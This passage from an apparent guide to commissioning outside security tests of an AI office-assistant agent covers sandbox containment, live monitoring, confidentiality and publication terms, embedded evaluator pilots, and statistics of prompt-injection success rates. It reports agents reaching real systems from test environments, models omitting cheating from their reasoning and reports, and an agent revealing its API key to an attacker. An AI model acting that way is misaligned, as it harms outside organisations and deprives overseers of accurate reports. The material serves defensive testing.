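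Simulation is better for measuring how often an agent does something like this. Testers can reset everything between runs, so nothing one agent leaves behind reaches the next, and they can give several models the same task without endangering a real maintainer.

However, a simulation can't settle how the agent would behave outside it. A model that recognises a simulation might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it treats nothing as real, as in Mythos 5's reasoning about the package. A bad result still matters, because an agent that attacks targets it believes are simulated will cause harm when it is mistaken, as happened in Irregular's tests. A clean result is weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

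### Checks before the first run

The office assistant's developer can turn these cases into a short set of checks. An engineer should first try to get out of the environment by every route the agent has: opening an outside web page, emailing an outside address, looking up a domain name and installing a public software package. All of these attempts should fail.

The engineer should repeat the checks on every machine the agent might reach, including its intended targets. Anthropic traced its open connection to machines that Claude accessed during the test, so checking only the agent's starting point might have missed it. The engineer should also repeat the checks after any change to the environment.

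A company that rents its model can't disconnect the test server completely, because the harness has to send each request to the laboratory. The company should allow the harness only that connection and keep the agent's tools on a separate network with no outside route. The company's firewall can't block any web search that runs on the laboratory's servers, so the company has to switch that off in its account with the laboratory.

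Every invented name in the scenario needs checking too. Internet standards reserve a few domain endings, such as ".test" and ".example", which nobody can register. An agent may recognise them as artificial, so the developer may prefer to buy a realistic domain and keep control of it. Software packages need the same care, as the PyPI incident shows, and so do email addresses and telephone numbers. Irregular recommends repeating the review before each run, because someone can register a matching domain after the scenario is written.

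The scope already requires invented data. Each run should also have its own short-lived credentials, and the engineer should revoke one in advance to confirm that it stops working. Staff names and internal details should stay out of the environment where possible. In an experiment published in April 2026, an agent in the AI Security Institute's test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

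Finally, someone should complete the task by the intended route. If the simulated supplier rejects every payment because of a bug, the assistant may look for another way to pay, and the testers could mistake this workaround for its normal behaviour. The institute is adding a similar check to its own tests.

### Watching a run and stopping it

The unsanctioned activity in the British test began on Saturday 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring alerted staff on Tuesday morning. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute concluded that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The delay is also a good reason for the office assistant's ban on unattended runs.

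Irregular explains that live monitoring is difficult in hacking tests because the agents constantly attack things, as instructed, so ordinary security tools raise alarms about legitimate work. Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards is unlikely to catch rare incidents. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, a reviewer who reads 100 transcripts at random has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

The office assistant is easier to watch because it has no legitimate reason to contact anything outside a short list. An alert on every other connection attempt would catch most problems without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions. The alert should come from the network, since the institute found that models did not reliably report cheating when asked and often left it out of their chain of thought. The chain of thought is still useful as a second source. OpenAI has monitors that read Astra's chain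 of thought and can trigger a security response to interrupt high-risk activity.

The scope lets testers stop a run themselves, so each session needs one named person who is watching and can stop it without asking permission. That person should stop the model, cut the network connection, revoke the run's credentials and preserve the machines for investigation. Anything the agent has already sent or published may remain outside the test environment, as the PyPI package did until the registry's own security systems removed it. The parties should rehearse a stop before the first real run.

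### Notifying people affected by a test

Outsiders often don't know that a test has affected them. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had detected nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account. A developer therefore can't rely on complaints to find out which organisations its tests have affected.

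After its agents acted on GitHub, AISI worked with the platform to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with. A platform can notify users whom a tester knows only by username.

For the office assistant, the developer could promise to send the owner of an outside system a first notice within 24 hours of confirming that the agent contacted it. The notice should give the time of contact, the addresses the agent used, any data or credentials it obtained, and a person to call. The owner needs this information to change passwords and search its records, so the notice should not wait until the parties agree on the cause. A later section covers the different rules for publishing flaws in the agent itself.

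Ordinary penetration tests rarely need a plan for notifying outsiders, but an agent test needs one from the start.

### Records and the retrospective right

A faulty configuration may go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and it found them in late July. By then a company needs to know which of its runs used that configuration. The SC Media commentary that proposes a retrospective right would have the tester keep a dated record of each run, containing:

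- the version of the environment or harness;
- the network access that was actually in force;
- the list of targets;
- the model and its safeguard settings;
- whether other customers shared the environment;
- an identifier for the stored evidence.

Under this right, the tester must tell a customer about a serious defect in any system the customer's runs used, even if the tester found the defect during someone else's test. Ordinary incident clauses usually cover only harm to the customer's own data, accounts or engagement. The customer can also ask the tester to check its past runs against the faulty configuration and report which were affected.

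Anthropic, a customer of Irregular, alerted it on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI, another customer, on 29 July. Large laboratories may be notified this quickly because they work closely with their testers, but a small customer may need a contract term that requires it. The duty need not burden the tester heavily, since SC Media would limit it to material defects in configurations that the customer used.

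A matching record shows only that a run was exposed to the fault. The customer also needs the transcript and network logs to find out whether the agent did anything. The example scope requires testers to delete their copies 30 days after the retest, which is too soon for this purpose. It should let testers keep run records and logs longer, perhaps for a year after release, and require them to store these securely because they contain working attacks. TechTarget reports that Randall Hunt of the consultancy Caylent recommends logs that nobody can alter. Such logs also protect both parties in a later dispute.

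### How much realism is worth the risk

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what a model could help them do. A developer might then release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. But Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

AISI plans to keep some internet access, with much finer controls, and to require a specific reason each time it grants it. This seems a better long-term approach for tests that need realism. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and a local copy of approved tools would meet much of that need. Testers can also imitate the websites an agent is likely to visit.

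An imitation website may lack options that the real one would offer an agent, because nobody thought to copy them. This matters most when testers are studying the agent's own choices, and less in a hijacking test, where the testers write the hostile page themselves. The office assistant's developer can therefore run its prompt injection tests on imitation pages with little loss, and leave the remaining questions for the limited trial with invited customers.

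The developer's level of risk also differs from that of a laboratory testing for hacking skill. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told TechTarget that the British test should not be compared directly with business use, because businesses don't receive agents with those safeguards removed. But an assistant with email and payment tools needs no hacking skill to send a false message to a real supplier, so the containment checks are still worthwhile.

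### Who is responsible for each control

Irregular and Anthropic both contributed to the failures in Irregular's tests. Irregular supplied the environment and the company name, and Anthropic gave its models a false description of the environment that it hadn't checked. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have validated the connections or reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup and assumptions. OpenAI says it will give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work.

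The developer usually knows most about what its agent can do, so it should warn the testers when a new version is more capable. AISI admits that it did not revisit its decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved. Whoever runs the environment has to show that the controls work, and the other party should check them independently.

For the office assistant, where the developer hosts the test server, the work could be divided as follows. The earlier contract terms on liability would still determine who pays for a failure.

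| Control | Who sets it up | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Network restrictions | Developer | Testers try to get out before the first run |
| Invented companies, domains and packages | Testers | Developer searches public registries before each run |
| Test credentials | Developer | Testers confirm that revoking them works |
| What the agent is told about its environment | Developer | Testers compare it with the actual settings |
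| Live watch and stop procedure | Testers | Developer takes part in a rehearsal |
| Run records and logs | Testers | Developer asks for one past run as a trial |
| Notice to outsiders | Developer | Testers confirm the facts but cannot delay the notice |

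## Confidentiality, publication rights and testers working inside the developer

When the office assistant is tested, the developer doesn't want competitors to learn about the product before launch, and the testers don't want the developer to see the attacks they are saving for the retest. A contract that makes "all information" confidential protects the developer but may stop the testers from warning anyone about a danger. The parties can avoid this by deciding, for each kind of secret, who must not learn it and when it stops being secret.

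### Sorting the secrets

| Secret | Who must not have it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The unreleased product, including its launch date | Competitors, the press, and the testers' colleagues who aren't on the job | Until launch |
| Model internals, such as architecture and training methods | Everyone outside the laboratory, apart from evaluators who need them | As long as they remain trade secrets |
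| The testers' methods and unused test items | The developer's engineers, and anyone who trains the model | Until the testers stop using them |
| Dangerous findings, such as a working attack | Anyone who has no part in repairing the flaw or protecting people from it | Until a fix or an agreed deadline |
| Users' data | The testers, unless the test can't work without it | Permanently |

People can reveal information about an unreleased product without mentioning it. In its confidentiality policy, METR (2026) warns staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens and about betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model can reveal something by elimination. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and tells only the researchers evaluating it which developer it came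 from.

Equally sensitive secrets can need protection for different lengths of time. METR (2026) puts release dates, architectures and training processes in its most sensitive class of data. A release date is useless to a rival after launch, but an architecture may stay valuable for years. A single expiry date for the whole contract would therefore not suit both.

Testers also need to keep some of their material secret from the developer. If the engineers see the hostile emails reserved for the retest, they may block those exact wordings and leave the weakness in place. OpenAI offers some outside testers "zero data retention", under which it doesn't keep what they send the model. The engineers still need the text of each successful attack, so the office assistant's testers can hand that over and keep back variations for the retest.

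Users' data is the easiest to deal with. The scope for the office assistant allows only invented records, so the testers shouldn't have any real data to protect.

### Why the client usually owns the report

In an ordinary penetration test, the client usually owns the report and decides who reads it. The testers keep their tools and general know-how, and promise not to reveal what they learn about the client's systems. This works well when the main purpose is to fix flaws, because the client has to fix them and publishing them beforehand would help attackers.

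Confidentiality works less well when other people rely on the result. Suppose a company commissions five tests, publishes the two with good results and withholds the other three. Both published reports may be accurate, but together they give a false picture. The suppliers and customers whom a hijacked assistant could harm have no right to see the other three. For frontier models, the people at risk may include organisations with no connection to the developer, as in the case of Hugging Face.

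A trade secret can also be something outsiders need to know. For example, a new design might let a model reason for longer while writing less of its reasoning down. The design would be valuable to competitors but would also weaken any safeguard that depends on reading the model's reasoning. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and laboratories told Reuters that such overlaps had caused arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Reuters, in The Indian Express).

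### Non-disclosure and approval before publication

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample clauses from its agreements with outside testers. They start with the usual confidentiality terms, under which OpenAI's confidential information includes the tester's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models, and the terms of the agreement. The tester may use the work for non-commercial research and publication only after OpenAI has reviewed it and approved it in writing.

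The duty of secrecy doesn't cover information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that the tester lawfully received from someone else. Research results are also exempt if they come from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available. Under one clause, the duty ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

That last exception is important for penetration tests because testers may also have tested a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Once OpenAI releases a model, testers may be freer to publish what they found in the public version. Results from the version without safeguards remain confidential because that version is never released, although they may be the best evidence of how much the safeguards matter.

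OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The sample clause requires OpenAI's approval without limiting the grounds for refusal, so a tester has to trust the company to keep to those two purposes. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with a note saying that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A legal team has an obvious reason to check for trade secrets, but the communications team's role is harder to justify because its usual job is to protect the company's reputation. Readers can't tell whether it asked for changes.

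A month earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on much better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft one week before publication, explicitly as a notice, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

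The office assistant's contract could work in much the same way if the testers plan to publish. The developer would get ten working days to correct errors and mark confidential passages, and the testers could publish if it didn't reply. The contract should also allow the testers to reveal its main terms, so they can tell readers who paid for the work and who had a say over the text.

### Redactions and the right to mention them

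A developer that can't block a report may still be able to remove parts of it. For the Frontier Risk Report, companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to those conclusions. METR acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note.

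A reader can trust such a statement more if its author has seen the missing text. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR (2025) commented publicly on what Anthropic had removed. METR (2026) did the same for the report on Claude Opus 4.6.

A review of redactions can miss evidence that the developer left out of its report from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of an Anthropic report that contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. The report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A clause about redactions should therefore also cover omitted evidence.

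Testers had weaker rights in a pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement to Reuters that October that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. They had never intended the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

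For the office assistant, the contract could limit redactions to credentials, source code, personal data and flaws the developer hasn't yet fixed. Each redaction would be visibly marked with its reason, and the testers could state, without revealing the missing passage, whether it affects their conclusions.

### Unfavourable findings and a fallback reader

A contract can also bar the developer from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable. thezvi reported that Apollo Research obtained this term from OpenAI in November 2026. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This protection is useful but incomplete, because an unfavourable finding is easy to dismiss without its evidence.

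The clause also cannot prevent testers from softening a report themselves. METR, which is unusually open about this, wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its decisions on the Frontier Risk Report. It had a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but a tester with less need of future access might have argued harder over the redactions.

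The companies could also withdraw without public disclosure at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Four companies appear in the report, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. METR offered this option to get companies to join a process that had no established template. It may have been an acceptable concession for a pilot, but in a regular assessment on the same terms, the companies with the worst results could withdraw.

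A fallback reader, entitled to the full report if the developer blocks publication or withdraws, would reduce the damage. This could be a committee of the board or a regulator. A board committee can read trade secrets without taking them outside the company and can act if managers have hidden a problem from the directors, but it is no help if the directors also want to hide the problem. A regulator is more independent but needs the staff and secure systems to handle the report.

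The tester also needs permission to send a report to a regulator. OpenAI's sample clauses allow disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the tester first tries to limit them, but they don't mention voluntary reports. Permission isn't an issue for European banks, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires them to give the authority overseeing their test a summary of the findings and their plans for fixing the problems.

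The office assistant's developer may have neither a board committee nor a regulator interested in its product. It could instead name an independent director in the contract. If it ordered the test to satisfy a large customer, that customer's security team would be a good choice.

### The embedded pilots of 2026

Embedded evaluators make confidentiality harder to manage, because they see things that nobody selected for the test.

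In the first of the 2026 pilots, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its agents. METR (2026) published more detailed findings that May. During the summer, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI. They first had two days on site and later returned twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

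The table compares the later, more formal arrangements. The terms come from The Straits Times, Mother Jones, thezvi, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A dash marks a detail missing from these accounts.

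| Engagement | People | Duration | Access | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One from each | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI devices that stayed on site | Some technical staff; OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators | Broad summary; evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Six | From October | Office, laptops, and systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may publicly question |
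| Apollo at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Two reports; no redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | – | – | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | – | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
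| Transluce at OpenAI | – | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, and safety documents | Pre-approved researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

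OpenAI announced its four agreements, which are for a first phase, on 16 November. It has also provisionally agreed with METR on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Anthropic gives METR the broadest access of any evaluator in the table, but even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The last exclusion could matter if a model's architecture makes it harder to monitor. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.

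Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a cybersecurity company, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get rotating teams of examiners who follow a process developed over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns the testing firm Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the deal as exactly the oversight people had asked for. Both can be right, since the access is a considerable advance but METR may have had time to examine only some parts of the company.

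### Developer attestations

Testers who work in a developer's office hear things that don't appear in any document. Over lunch, an engineer at the office assistant's developer might tell a tester that someone switched off the approved-supplier check during a staff trial. The engineer could be wrong, or the tester could have misheard. If the tester publishes the remark, the company may accuse them of repeating gossip, and other employees may stop talking to testers.

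Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it in a developer attestation or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Testers need the right to report a refusal, because otherwise OpenAI could keep any spoken remark out of a report by not answering. Even with that right, readers might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, not what it was. Testers should therefore look for independent evidence first. In the office assistant's case, they could ask for the trial's payment logs, which would show whether the check was running. A contract should also set a deadline for each request, perhaps five working days, after which testers can treat silence as a refusal.

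### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge on access

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The terms announced in November started a dispute over whether OpenAI was keeping that promise.

Critics compare the assessors' access with an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow in scope and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

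OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that independent experimenters would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. It had also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA.

OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Assessors can request attestations and ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI says it developed its procedures with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It presents the programme as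 part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for outside assessment but doesn't guarantee evaluators the same access as an employee.

The November terms fall short of Altman's pledge. An employee who could speak freely only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would not have ordinary access. Anthropic, a competitor with similar secrets, had agreed to go further a month earlier. But much of the criticism concerns the gap between the pledge and the programme, and the individual assessments may still be worthwhile. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics thezvi quotes, called them reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

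Apollo's publication terms also improve on those of the summer pilot. Apollo can explain the effect of redactions, while evaluators in the pilot couldn't even disclose the redactions on their own. For people outside OpenAI, this may be more useful than giving Apollo another internal system to search.

### The three dismissals

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. People familiar with the matter initially told The Wall Street Journal that the company had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Fuller accounts differ for each researcher, and only one of them says the explanation they received directly involved METR.

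In a public statement on 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three fired researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The statement doesn't identify the information or its recipient.

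Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

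Balesni's case centres on Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni said investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the three's chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni also said he shared a proposal on model design with Greenblatt only after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and he had removed company secrets. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, the news site that published a story on OpenAI's Astra model before the leak investigation.

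Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI did not object to the access itself.

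All three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons, but it has asked the public to accept a serious accusation without seeing any.

The effect on outside testing depends only partly on the answer. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). In a staff memo, a research leader at OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

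The approved list that OpenAI introduced in November gives employees a clearer rule, but it also lets the company choose whom evaluators hear from. A small developer can do better with one page of rules. For the office assistant, any engineer could answer the testers' questions in a shared channel that keeps a record, and could ask for a private interview if the subject was sensitive. The page would list the few topics that need permission, such as other customers' data and the laboratory's confidential terms. The developer would also promise not to punish anyone who answered in good faith within those rules.

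### How testers protect what they learn

A developer has reason to worry about leaks even if it trusts the testers' intentions. Reuters reported that laboratories have discussed having their employees observe embedded evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Applying the ban to whole organisations would hurt the few able to do this work, such as METR, which had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI by November. It seems more sensible to apply it to individuals, with separate teams that can't see each other's files.

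METR's confidentiality policy, which describes its measures as of 17 February 2026, shows what a careful tester can offer. METR checks the background and references of people it hires. In one-to-one training, new staff practise answering awkward questions without revealing confidential information. METR puts one of six confidentiality levels in the names of documents and chat channels. Only researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs, and they keep their changes to METR's testing code in a separate copy that other colleagues can't open. Staff also log slips and near misses.

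These measures contributed to METR's SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. A developer choosing a tester should know which type the tester has.

METR then had two security incidents that showed where its controls were weak. In March 2026, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind an application that AI had largely written. A flaw in the application silently switched off the login check, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets software use a model, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks the attacker used model credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

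METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use many tokens and produce many spurious errors. It also had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key. The separation between projects worked. The researcher had no access to sensitive models, so the attacker got access only to public models. METR's security consultant, Calif, checked its findings.

In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff, possibly to gain access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished evaluation data through its public transcript viewer. That data was supposed to come only from non-sensitive models, but it mistakenly included some sensitive model output. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid them a bounty. METR believes the attackers never discovered it. METR has since separated its public applications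 from its internal systems, hired a security lead and made its credentials expire sooner.

METR deserves credit for publishing these details, although it first showed the post to several AI companies and made minor wording changes in response. The incidents also suggest terms for the office assistant's contract. The testers should keep the developer's keys and data off personal machines and accounts. Each key should expire when the test ends and have a hard spending limit, so that the $6,000 cap in the scope can be enforced. The testing firm should also report any suspected breach of its own systems within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know whether the attacker reached the developer's material.

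Laptops issued by the developer can prevent some of these problems. In the summer pilot, OpenAI's devices never left its premises, so a theft from METR or Redwood would not have exposed their contents. But a company can usually monitor its own devices, so the developer being assessed could read the evaluators' unused test items and notes from confidential interviews. The developer can agree not to read those files, but it is safer for the testers to keep them on their own machines and leave the developer's data out of them.

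## Turning test runs into findings

One working exploit is usually enough to report a flaw in ordinary software. Attacks on an agent succeed only some of the time, so a finding about the office assistant needs to include the attack's success rate as well as an example. If no attack worked, the report needs to state how many attempts the testers made.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If testers send the assistant a hostile invoice 200 times and the payment simulator accepts the forbidden payment twice, the attack success rate is 1%.

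A real attacker can usually try again, so the chance of at least one success often matters more than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and 100 attempts, this is about 63%.

| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw |
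|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | About 3,000 |

A flaw that appears in only 0.1% of runs is still worth finding, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of the assistant's customers. The example scope allows $20 of model use per run and $6,000 in total, which would cover 300 runs if every run reached its limit. At that rate, searching for such a flaw would take about 3,000 runs and cost about $60,000.

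The formula also gives an upper limit on the success rate when every attack fails. If the true rate were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. After 300 failures, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as 129 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The result is very good, but the test is too small to support the headline.

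### Why real attempts depart from the formula

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose one of the testers' ten hostile emails works 10% of the time and the other nine never work. The average success rate is 1%, which the formula turns into a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But an attacker who picks one of the emails at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

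Published results show the same effect. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a strong attack got through the defences of Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

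*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by giving each harmful request its own success probability. It models the spread of those probabilities with a beta distribution, a curve defined by two numbers, α and β. Testers make a few attempts at each request, fit α and β to the results, and estimate the chance of at least one success in a larger number of attempts, N, as 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. With α = 1 and β = 99, for example, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 50%. The method can save a small company money, though the accuracy of its estimate depends on how well the curve fits.

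Attempts can also affect each other if testers don't reset the environment between runs, as happened in the British test.

Testers must also say how they combine repeated attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes between measuring whether an attack succeeds at least once in k attempts and whether it succeeds every time. For an attack with a 50% success rate, the first measure gives 97% over five attempts and the second gives 3%. The first suits an attacker who can keep sending emails unnoticed, while the second is more relevant if a single failure would alert the user.

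### Attackers who adapt

All these calculations assume a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers study their target and rewrite attacks that fail. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* measured the difference this makes in January 2025. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it tested is long out of date, but the test design is still useful.

CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, messaging and banking tools. In each scenario, the agent worked on a legitimate task and came across text meant to divert it to a malicious one. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the malicious task. The strongest attack in the original framework succeeded 11% of the time.

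Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about a product to hijack it. A company that had run only the published attacks would have badly underestimated the danger.

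CAISI also tried attacks with five different malicious goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt independently had a 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded at least once, so some must have had a much lower chance than others.

### What competitions measure

Public competitions let developers see what hundreds of attackers can find. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. When the researchers ran a selection of the attacks, a single query made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models.

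*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a newer and harder competition, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models. Participants had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing the attack in its final answer. In most scenarios, software checked the action and a model graded the answer. Gray Swan ran the contest with sponsorship from frontier laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute, and hid the models' names from participants.

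The attackers succeeded 8,648 times and broke every model at least once. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that these differences did not consistently follow the models' capability. The office assistant's developer therefore can't assume that renting a more capable model will make its product harder to hijack.

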